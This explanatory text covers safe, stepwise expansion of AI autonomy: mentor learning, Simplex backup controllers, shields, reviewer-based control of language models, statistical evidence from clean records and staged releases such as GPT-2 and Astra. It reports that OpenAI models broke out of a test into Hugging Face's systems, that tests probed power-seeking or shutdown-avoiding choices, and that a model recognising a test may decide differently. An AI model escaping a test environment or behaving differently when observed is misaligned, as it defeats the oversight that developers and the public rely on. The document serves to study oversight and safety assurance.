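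The algorithm must also measure similarity perfectly, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an open problem. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimeters across. They normally carry about the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimeters, a system that compared only their sizes would wrongly treat them as alike. The algorithm also requires a lot of computation, and Plaut and colleagues say it is not ready for practical use.

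Because the mentor sets the standard, these theorems show how a system can take over the mentor's work but not how it can do the work better. But Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the system can approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result assumes finitely many situations and hypotheses about the world.

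### Doing nothing when nobody can help

As the number of AI systems grows, giving each one a human supervisor may become impractical. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied a system that has no mentor. In each round, it either abstains, which scores 0, or follows a policy that already works well in familiar situations. Following the policy scores at most 1, with no lower limit. This score changes by at most L for each unit of distance from the familiar situations, and the system learns about the policy only by following it.

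Many standard algorithms start by trying every option once, which can be disastrous here. Liaw and Plaut prove that a system that always acts in its first round can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough for their average distance to be infinite.

Caution does not always help either. Suppose a task has 1,000 rounds and every situation is at a distance of 1,000. In one world, the policy scores 1 everywhere. In another, its score falls by 1 with each unit of distance, so it scores −999 in every round. The system cannot tell which world it is in until it acts. Trying the policy once loses 999 points in the second world, while never trying it gives up 1,000 points in the first. No algorithm can do well in both, because no situation is near enough to try the policy without a large loss.

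When some situations are closer to familiar ones, the system can learn from them. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar situations, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, and never acts outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and acts in each one until it can conclude with high confidence from the results there that the policy does harm. For a million rounds, the radius is 13.8, so with L at 1, one bad decision loses at most about 14 in a task that could earn up to a million.

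This algorithm acts inside the trusted region until the evidence shows harm, whereas SafeOpt needs evidence that an action is safe before trying it. The length of the task fixes the region's size in advance. Liaw and Plaut suggest that good results in one cube could justify extending the region around it, but their algorithm does not do this.

In their model, any loss can be made up if the task is long enough, so no error is irreparable in every case. They also assume doing nothing is always harmless. The shop must settle claims within fourteen days, so for it, doing nothing is harmless only until the deadline.

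### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers came to a similar idea when they wanted to replace parts of the control software in a running plant without letting an error in the new part cause an accident. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented the Simplex architecture for this purpose, and Lui Sha published a general account of it in 2001. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

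Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly, but they cannot verify a fast one. The fast program may reorder the list but not add, delete or change items, and a small program checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does. The method works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than verifying the program that sorted it.

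The backup should be simple because engineers have limited time to make software reliable. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarizes Sha's 2001 model, in which a program's reliability over a fixed period is e^(−complexity/effort). Suppose a team has 10 units of effort, and the full-featured program has a complexity of 1.

| How the team spends its effort | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One complex program | 90.5% |
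| Three complex programs that vote | 83.3% |
| Two complex programs, the second as backup | 96.7% |
| One complex program, with a backup a tenth as complex | 99.6% |

Three programs do worse than one because each gets only a third of the effort. The figures depend on the programs failing independently and, for the designs with a backup, on a perfect check that detects every failure. According to Foo, Sha acknowledged that these conditions are hard to achieve.

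### When the trusted controller takes over

In a moving machine, there may be no way to check whether a command from the complex controller is correct. Sha's solution checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine stable after the command. If it might not be able to, the system rejects the command. Otherwise, the system accepts the command without confirming that it is correct.

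The recovery region is the set of states from which the simple controller can always recover. It plays the same role as the return condition for SafeMDP's rover. The switching program has to hand over control before the machine leaves this region, and therefore well before an accident. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 meters per second and the simple controller can slow it by 5 meters per second every second, so it needs 40 meters to stop. If the program checks the car ten times a second and the complex controller could be accelerating at the same rate between checks, then by the next check the car might be 2 meters closer and going fast enough to need about 42 meters to stop. The program therefore has to switch when the car is about 44 meters from the wall.

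For more complicated machines, engineers can use a Lyapunov function, which is somewhat like a measure of energy that the simple controller always reduces. The states where this function is below a certain value form a region that the machine will not leave while the simple controller controls it. Foo describes how Sha looked for the largest such region that fits inside the machine's operating limits.

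Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for this aircraft, while its backup uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller can fly more efficiently than the backup, but it should stay within conditions where the backup could keep the aircraft stable.

The engineers still have to prove that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the program that switches between the two, and that the simple controller will run on time. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) addresses the risk of corruption by running the learned components and the safety-critical ones in strongly isolated parts of the same chip. On timing, Adhikary and Dey (2026) point out in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid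 Systems* that existing methods for designing backup controllers set no deadline for correcting a dangerous course.

The recovery region also depends on conditions outside the software. On an icy road where the car can brake only half as hard, it needs 80 meters to stop, so a program that still switches at 44 meters will switch too late.

### Widening the recovery region

Calculations of the recovery region are usually cautious. They overestimate the range of states the simple controller might take the machine into, so the region is too small and the simple controller takes over when it doesn't need to. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) enlarges the region while the machine is running.

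Suppose engineers have so far proved only that the car can stop safely from speeds up to 15 meters per second. When the complex controller tries to drive at 16, the trusted controller takes over as usual. A program then works out what would have happened if the trusted controller had started braking once the car reached 16. If it can prove that the car would have stopped safely, it adds this state to the region, along with every state the car would have passed through while stopping. The next time, the complex controller may drive at 16 in the same place.

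If the proof fails, the program looks for a patch, a short series of commands that would bring the car back into the known region. The trusted controller can then use this patch too, which improves it. Since the program keeps the results of its proofs, it needs fewer new proofs as it adapts to a particular complex controller. Maderbacher and colleagues applied the method to a simulated racing car, among other cases.

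This is stepwise expansion, but unusually, every proof is about the trusted controller. Engineers therefore never need to understand the complex controller and can replace it with another. The method can also enforce some deadlines, such as a rule that one event must follow another within a set time, because the trusted controller can act to meet them. Blocking actions alone cannot do this. However, the proofs depend on an accurate mathematical model of the machine, and the shop has no such model of its customers.

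### Shields for systems that are still learning

A shield is a program that corrects a system's individual actions instead of taking control for a longer period. In reinforcement learning, it lets the system learn by trial and error while preventing trials that could lead to an accident. Maderbacher and colleagues note that when the possible states can be listed, a program can use methods from model checking and game theory to compute a shield from a model of the environment and a safety rule.

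The computation assumes that an opponent chooses the outcome of each action. Suppose a warehouse robot uses one or two units of charge at every step, even when it waits, and must never run out of charge away from its charger. The program first marks every state in which the robot is stranded. It then marks every state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. One square from the charger, the robot needs at least 2 units of charge, since the step home might use both. At d squares away, it needs at least 2d.

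While the robot is learning, the shield allows a step only if, in the worst case, the robot will still have enough charge to return to the charger. Otherwise, it substitutes a permitted step, such as one towards the charger. With a full charge of 10 units, the robot can always go at least two squares out. If the operator then measures the motors and establishes that no step uses more than 1 unit, the program can recompute the shield, and the robot can go five squares out. The better measurement lets the robot act on its own in a larger area, without any change to the learning algorithm. However, if the robot sometimes uses 3 units per step when carrying heavy loads, the original shield could leave it stranded.

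### Language models under review

Control-style protocols for language models have the same general structure. A strong model that developers do not fully trust does the work. A weaker model they do trust, or a person, reviews the work and makes the decision or takes over in doubtful cases. Anthropic used a related arrangement with Fable 5, sending some users' requests to a weaker model.

Neither the reviewer nor the trusted model has a proven recovery region. Engineers can calculate a car's braking distance, but nobody can calculate which changes to a company's software or finances a weaker model could fix. The decision to hand over therefore depends on the reviewer's judgment of each case. Developers often trust the weaker model because it isn't capable enough to do much harm, but that can also limit how well it judges the stronger model's work. Operators therefore have to measure how well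 the whole arrangement works.

### Where handing back stops working

Frequent handovers can cancel out the system's benefit. If the shop gets 10,000 requests a day and the assistant hands back 10% of them, clerks who take three minutes per case will spend 50 hours a day on them in total. Reducing the share to 1% would save 45 of those hours, but only if the assistant can tell which cases are doubtful. Clerks who see a thousand harmless cases a day may also start approving them without looking closely.

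A reviewer may also be unable to judge an action. A clerk can compare a refund claim with the carrier's records, but probably can't tell whether a long change to the shop's pricing software contains a serious error. Suppose one proposed action in 1,000 would cause a disaster and the reviewer catches 90% of these. Then one in every 10,000 proposed actions is a disastrous one that gets through, and the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 proposed actions is about 63%. Catching 99% lowers that chance to about 10%. The reviewer could reject everything they don't understand, but this would also block the work the shop wanted a more capable system for.

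In the mentor model, the system asks what the mentor would do, so the mentor never has to evaluate an unfamiliar plan. The drawback is that the system then does the work the mentor's way. Simplex avoids this trade-off when a simple test shows that recovery is still possible, but relatively few tasks outside sorting and physical control have such a test.

Waiting for a warning works poorly when harm is delayed. If the assistant replaces a supplier's bank details with a fraudster's, nothing looks wrong until the shop pays its bills at the end of the month. Even if the clerks then take over every decision, they can't get the money back. The same delay would mislead Liaw and Plaut's algorithm, which learns from the score it receives after each action. A mentor who understands the long-term consequences can prevent the change, but only if the assistant asks before making it.

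Some tasks are unsafe to stop halfway. An aircraft cannot pause in the air, so the 777 needs a backup that can fly it. A surgical robot that stops during an operation may leave the patient worse off than if it had never started. A person also needs time to understand the situation before taking over. If a human driver needs five seconds to take control of the car at 20 meters per second, the car travels 100 meters before it begins to brake, so the handover has to start 140 meters from the wall instead of 40. When nobody can take over quickly enough, the system has to ask before it begins the part of the task that it cannot safely interrupt.

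## How much evidence one step needs

Once the shop's assistant stops handing a type of claim back to a person, nobody catches its mistakes before they reach the customer. So the shop tests each step before allowing it. The more cases it tests, the lower the error rate it can show. A few hundred cases can be enough for everyday errors, but no practical test is large enough for rare disasters, so the operator needs other evidence for those.

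### What a clean record supports

Suppose the assistant decides n claims and the clerks find no mistakes. Its true error rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance that n independent claims all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ (ln 20)/n ≈ 3/n.

The limit is 1% with 300 clean claims and 0.1% with 3,000. Conformal risk control needs only 99 clean claims for a tolerance of 1%, because it limits the average harm over many possible samples and allows more unlucky ones.

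The formula assumes that the claims are independent, so thirty claims from one fraudster should count as little more than one. It also assumes that future claims resemble the tested ones and that the clerks notice every mistake. If they notice only 80% of mistakes, the limit rises to 3.75/n.

A test that allows no mistakes also rejects many good systems. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.2% is five times better than a 1% tolerance requires, but it has only a 55% chance of getting through 299 claims without a mistake. The shop can allow a mistake or two if it tests more claims:

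| Mistakes allowed | Claims needed for a 1% limit | Chance that an assistant with a 0.2% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |

The shop has to choose a row before it starts. If it starts with the first row and moves down whenever the assistant makes a mistake, a bad assistant gets several chances to pass, and the confidence level falls below 95%.

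### Utah's prescription pilot

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments from a short list of creams and other topical drugs. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review: a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

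If the first 100 prescriptions were all correct, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate would be about 3%. If 500 were all correct, it would be about 0.6%. These figures are calculated from the stage sizes and are not part of the pilot's stated reasoning.

At the end of the first stage, a system that gets 3% of its prescriptions wrong could still have a clean record. Over the next 400 patients, it would make about 12 mistakes, and the physician would find them only after the prescriptions had gone out. This may be acceptable for a skin cream, which a patient can usually stop using, but it would be much harder to accept for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

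A weekly sample is better at confirming a low error rate over a long period than at catching a sudden change. Suppose the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week. If she found no mistakes for a year, that would put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the error rate. But if the rate suddenly rose to 2%, each week's sample would have only a one-in-three chance of including a mistake.

The legal terms also limit how far the pilot can expand. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) permits only the services in the company's proposal, for twelve months. Any change to the proposal needs written approval from all parties. The state also declares that the permission is not an endorsement.

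### Many steps and many candidates

The earlier 36% chance that twenty independent approvals are all sound is a worst case, which applies when every proposal is slightly too risky. A shop that proposes only safe additions has no bad one to approve, but the shop runs tests because it doesn't know which proposals are safe.

Splitting one 5% error allowance equally among the twenty tests fixes this, giving each test 0.25%. The chance of approving any bad proposal is then at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent. The limit from a clean record becomes (ln 400)/n, or about 6/n. Because 400 is 20 squared, this is exactly twice the earlier limit, so each step needs about 600 clean claims instead of 300.

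An operator who doesn't know how many steps there will be can give each later step a smaller share of the 5%. For example, step k can get 5%/(k(k + 1)), since these shares never add up to more than 5%. The first step then needs about 370 clean claims and the twentieth about 900.

Choosing among many candidates causes a similar error within a single step. Suppose engineers build 50 versions of the assistant, test each on 300 claims and keep one that makes no mistakes. If every version has a true error rate of 1%, the chance that at least one makes no mistakes is still about 92%, so the clean record of the version they keep is mostly luck.

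The shop could share the error allowance among the 50 versions, but each would then need about 690 clean claims, or 34,500 in total. Choosing a version first and then testing it on 300 new claims requires fewer claims. When engineers fix a failed version and try again, the final test also needs claims that played no part in the fixes. If they reuse the old test claims, they will eventually produce a version that handles those particular claims well.

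### Harms too rare for testing

Doubling a test of 300 claims is easy, but the same formula becomes discouraging when the harm is fatal. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles that people drive. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse than human drivers.

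Aviation has stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated how long a test would run before the first failure:

| Copies running at once | Expected time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
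| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A reliable estimate would need more than one failure and therefore an even longer test.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that an observer with no prior opinion about a program, who has seen it run for t hours without failing, should give it only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. Someone who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must therefore either observe a billion failure-free hours first or have strong reasons for confidence before the test begins.

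They looked for such reasons and found that each had limits. Fixing faults as they appear gives diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults show up first. In one program they examined, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Running several independently written programs side by side has limited benefit, since they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

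A developer's past successes also give only modest support. If the developer starts with no opinion about how reliable a method is, and the method succeeds in all of its first n uses, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe expansions, the chance that the eleventh is safe is about 92%, and even this assumes that the eleventh is similar to the first ten.

Littlewood and Strigini accepted that stepwise improvement, a series of small changes each followed by a long period of use, could in principle turn an ordinary product into an extremely reliable one. For this to work, engineers must understand how the parts interact, so that improving one part doesn't weaken another. In some large programs, fixes eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommended small changes but denied that such changes solve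 the problem in general.

Faster computers have since made long simulated tests practical. But Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulation is realistic and recognizes every failure. They also rejected the idea that their earlier work had set one numerical limit for all software, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

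Doubt about the safety argument itself can outweigh everything else. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an engineer who is 90% sure of an argument that the chance of an accident per mission is one in 10 million. If the argument is wrong, the chance might be one in 100. The engineer should then expect

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³,

or about one in 1,000. Making the original argument's figure even smaller would change almost nothing. Such doubt is reasonable, since Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, point to the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where safety assessments were badly wrong.

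### Using past operation to justify a little more

An operator can make the smaller claim that nothing will go wrong during the next limited period. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses aircraft as an example. A new type might make a thousand test flights before approval and hundreds of millions over its lifetime. The tests may justify confidence in the first six months with a few aircraft, but not in the whole lifetime. If those six months go well, they add to the evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet.

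Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to work out how far each period can extend. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a full description of how probable each failure rate is, and updates it as results come in. Engineers can rarely justify a full prior, so the conservative version requires only a few facts about it and assumes the least favorable prior that fits them.

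In the simplest case, the only information available is the probability that the system has no dangerous fault. Suppose engineers put this at 90%, and the system then runs for a year without an accident. The operator wants to know the chance of an accident in the next five years. A fault that causes accidents very often would probably have caused one already, and a fault that causes them extremely rarely will probably not cause one in the next five years. The worst case is a fault between these extremes, with about a 69% chance of causing no accident in the first year but only a 16% chance of causing none in the following five.

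After the clean year, the probability that such a fault exists has fallen from 10% to about 7%. Multiplying this by the 84% chance that the fault shows up over the five years gives about a 6% chance of an accident. Since this is the worst case, the operator can be at least 94% confident of avoiding one. The prior confidence needed for other periods is as follows.

| Next period, compared with past safe operation | Prior confidence in no fault needed for 95% confidence of no accident |
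|---|---|
| 1/25 as long | 7% |
| 1/5 as long | 50% |
| Equally long | 82% |
| 5 times as long | 92% |
| 100 times as long | 95% |

An operator with little prior confidence can therefore expand safely only in small steps. In the last row, the final confidence is almost the same as the prior confidence, because a short record is very weak evidence about a period 100 times as long.

The lengths in the table measure total use, so a growing fleet uses up the permitted amount faster. At the prior confidence in the fourth row, one accident-free year can justify five more if the fleet stays the same size, but only about another year and a half if a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate. Bishop and colleagues show that doubling production after five years would cut the justified period from 7.2 years to 5.8. Doubling the number of claims the assistant handles would likewise shorten the shop's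 justified period.

Complex systems that rely on machine learning are unlikely to have no faults, so Bishop and colleagues use prior confidence that the failure rate is below some very low bound. Over a short period, this gives nearly the same result as prior confidence that the system has no faults. In their example, a developer is 80% confident that its cars cause at most one accident per 100 million kilometers, and wants 90% confidence of no accident. After one car has driven safely for a month, three cars can drive for the next month. The developer needs other evidence for the initial 80%, such as simulations and tests on closed tracks.

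The model also has no way to continue after an accident, which destroys the confidence built up so far. This is reasonable early on, since an accident in the first 100,000 kilometers would be a strong sign that the car is unsafe. But even a very safe fleet will have some accidents over billions of kilometers. By then, the operator can estimate the accident rate with ordinary statistics. Bishop and colleagues leave the period in between to future work.

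### Forecasting rare behavior in language models

A clean record doesn't show how close the system came to failing each time, but developers can often measure this for a language model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such measurements in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that a small test would miss.

A model that refuses a dangerous request once might answer the same request on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behavior its elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many responses or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer. They then extrapolate from the highest elicitation probabilities in the test to the highest in a much larger set of queries.

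Jones and colleagues extrapolate by assuming that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. In practice, they fit a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test, after transforming them so that this pattern becomes a straight line.

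They tested this on Anthropic models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. The clean-record formula is much less informative here. After 900 queries without a failure, it allows a failure rate of up to 0.33%, or 300 failures in 90,000 queries.

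Across all test sizes in this experiment, the forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and they underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that extrapolated from the whole distribution underestimated it 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues also asked models with different instructions to choose between two actions, one of which might gain the model power or prevent its shutdown. The forecasts worked there too, although a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it does in open-ended work.

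With this method, an operator planning an expansion can get a warning before the first failure and update the forecast as use grows. But the forecast is an extrapolation with no guaranteed confidence level. Jones and colleagues tested the method on query sets at most about a thousand times larger than the original, and always drew both sets from the same source. Queries from a person who keeps rewriting a request until it works would come from a different source. The shop could therefore forecast how often ordinary customers will trigger a wrong refund, but not how often a fraudster who studies the assistant will.

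### A good average can hide a bad condition

Self-driving taxis have one of the largest safety records of any AI system that acts in the physical world. In November 2026, Fortune reported on Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million miles driven by its driverless taxis through that June. Waymo found that the taxis had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Similar incidents had happened before. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it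 offered them, including those outside California (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026), but continued to drive on city streets.

The record and the restriction are compatible. The 82% figure counts crashes with injuries, and Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction zones, so those incidents would not affect it. The figure is also an average over all miles, and very few of those miles pass a freeway closure. As an illustration, if the cars met one closure every 100,000 miles, they would have met 2,700 in 270 million miles. Even if they had handled every one correctly, the upper 95% confidence limit on their error rate at closures would be about one in 900, however many safe miles they had driven elsewhere.

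An operator who wants assurance for each condition has to count the cases for each condition separately. If the shop divides its claims into ten types and shares the 5% error allowance among them, it needs about 530 clean claims of each type to support a limit of 1%, or 5,300 in total. For a type that makes up one claim in 1,000, collecting 530 examples would take about 530,000 claims. The shop would do better to write test claims of that type, as a carmaker can build a road closure on a test track.

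The California restriction also shows how an operator or regulator can reverse an expansion. The state withdrew permission for the condition in which the cars had failed, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo could continue city driving, for which there was separate evidence. If the regulator had approved the cars based only on their average performance across all conditions, it would not have been obvious which driving to restrict.

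### When an update voids the evidence

Correcting a problem usually means changing the software, and the old record then belongs to a system that no longer exists. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They find this too strict, because a small change seldom ruins a system and the old record is still relevant, even though it can't simply be added to the new system's record.

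How much of the old record still counts depends on the change. If the shop adds an independent check that can only block payments and doesn't interfere with anything else, the old limit on wrong payments still applies, because the old system would have made every wrong payment the new one makes. Repairing one known fault gives weaker assurance because repairs sometimes introduce new faults. Retraining a language model gives the least, since it can change the response to any input, including those the model used to handle well. After retraining, the shop cannot add the old claims to the new ones and divide three by the total.

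Conservative Bayesian inference can give the old record partial weight. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. Engineers are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, yet 1,000 winter trials without a failure replace only about 120 summer trials. More winter trials add less and less, because they can't remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is as safe. The car's software stays the same, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

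Salako and colleagues cover new versions of a system and found that an excellent record for the old version can even reduce confidence in the new one. In several of their examples, confidence peaked when the old version had about 500 million failure-free trials, then fell. A long clean record suggests that the old version was extremely safe, but the engineers' assumptions still allow for a worse new version, and the safer the old version was, the easier it is for the new one to be worse.

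Frequent updates limit how much evidence an operator can collect. Bishop and colleagues note that their model applies to consumer cars only for the short periods between upgrades, unless the developer can show that the upgrades don't reduce safety. A company that replaces its language model every few months may never collect enough cases to be confident that any one version has a very low error rate.

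The shop can check each update with less work by comparing it with the old version. Suppose the old assistant has handled 3,000 claims without a mistake, so its error rate is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. The shop then gives the next 3,000 claims to both versions, but only the old one's decisions take effect. If the two disagree on 60 claims, the clerks need to check only those 60. The new version can be wrong only when it makes the same mistake as the old one or when the two disagree. If the clerks find that it made no mistakes in the 60 disagreements, each of these error rates is at most 0.1%, so its total error rate is at most 0.2%. The confidence in this total is at least 90%, because the two 5% error allowances add up.

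This comparison works for single decisions but not for longer conversations, where each reply affects what the customer writes next. It is also reliable only if the new version would decide the same way when its decisions took effect, and a model that can recognize a test may decide differently.

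## Releasing a finished model in stages

Tests before release can't reproduce everything users will do with a model, so AI companies often widen access gradually. In staged deployment, a company gives a finished model to a small group, or allows it only for low-risk uses, and checks the results before going further.

Suppose the company that supplies the shop's assistant has trained a new model. It first gives the model to two shops, which may use it to draft replies but not to pay refunds. The supplier records every draft, and clerks mark any that promise money the shop doesn't owe. After 3,000 drafts without such a promise, the supplier adds twenty shops and lets the model pay small refunds. If the model pays a claim that a clerk has refused, the supplier withdraws it from every shop and returns to the old model.

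The rules for each stage of a release set out who has access, which uses and tools they are allowed, what the supplier monitors, and what triggers the next stage or a withdrawal. The supplier should write down both triggers in advance, because a supplier that chooses its criterion after seeing the results can usually find one that the model meets.

To withdraw the model, the supplier must also have kept control of it. If the model runs on the supplier's computers and the shops reach it over the internet, the supplier can switch it off within minutes. But if the supplier has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone with a copy can keep using it.

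### GPT-2

An early case is GPT-2, a language model that the AI company OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it maliciously, for instance to produce misleading news articles in bulk. So at first it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

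These stages differed in model size, since anyone could download each version once it was out. Outside researchers could study how convincing a version's text was, and how reliably software could detect it, before OpenAI released a larger one. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But it couldn't monitor how the published weights were used on other people's computers, and it couldn't have recalled any version if it had found misuse.

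*How we think about safety and alignment* explains that OpenAI was this cautious because it used to expect powerful AI to arrive in one sudden jump, and the only way to prepare for that was to treat weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects a long series of increasingly useful systems, and it practices "iterative deployment", in which experience with each released system helps to make the next one safe. GPT-2 is weak evidence for releasing models in stages, because although OpenAI found no serious misuse, the model may have been too weak to do the harm OpenAI feared.

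### Tying stages to what a model can do

OpenAI decided the timing of GPT-2's stages as it went along. Large AI companies have since written safety frameworks that set out in advance the safeguards a model needs once it has a certain dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, covers severe harm, meaning harm that kills or badly injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each.

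| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
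| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model that reaches the High level needs security controls while OpenAI develops it and safeguards against severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs those safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out which protections would be adequate at the Critical level.

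The process starts with automated tests of the model's abilities. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's leaders, uses the results to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, a document lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each and the risk that remains. The group then recommends whether to deploy the model, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A big change in the conditions of use, such as publishing the weights, can require a new assessment of the same model.

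In the shop's test, a clean result leads to more permission, and a good system may fail by bad luck. A capability test carries the opposite risk, because if testers fail to draw out a dangerous ability, the developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs. OpenAI therefore tests versions of its models that rarely refuse requests, gives them the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

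Astra was the first model to reach Critical, in 2026. The 2025 framework anticipated that OpenAI would update it before any model got that far. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical hacking ability, and on August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as a plan. However, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, both because of Astra and because its models had broken out of a test in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

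On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), using the 2025 framework's definition, and judged its new safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities, and a program for people who defend computer systems was to follow. The general and restricted releases therefore used the same model with different permissions.

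Other companies' frameworks have much in common with OpenAI's. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by an organization that evaluates AI models, lists commitments such as halting development if a model gains a dangerous ability before safeguards are ready, and testing models in ways that don't underestimate their abilities. But METR notes that each policy takes its own approach to risk. For example, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own that September. OpenAI has since addressed manipulation in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes the company's method for assessing that risk as still at an early stage.

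OpenAI's framework also allows it to weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the competitor and conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. The protection required for a model can therefore fall even though the model is no safer.

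### From fifty organizations to the public

Anthropic released its Mythos-class models in 2026 in more distinct stages. On April 7, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public, saying that the model's abilities could reshape cybersecurity (Anthropic, 2026). Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, in which organizations such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation would use the model to secure important software.

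The delay was meant to give defenders a head start. The software developer Willison (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, but Anthropic thought it was so good at finding flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

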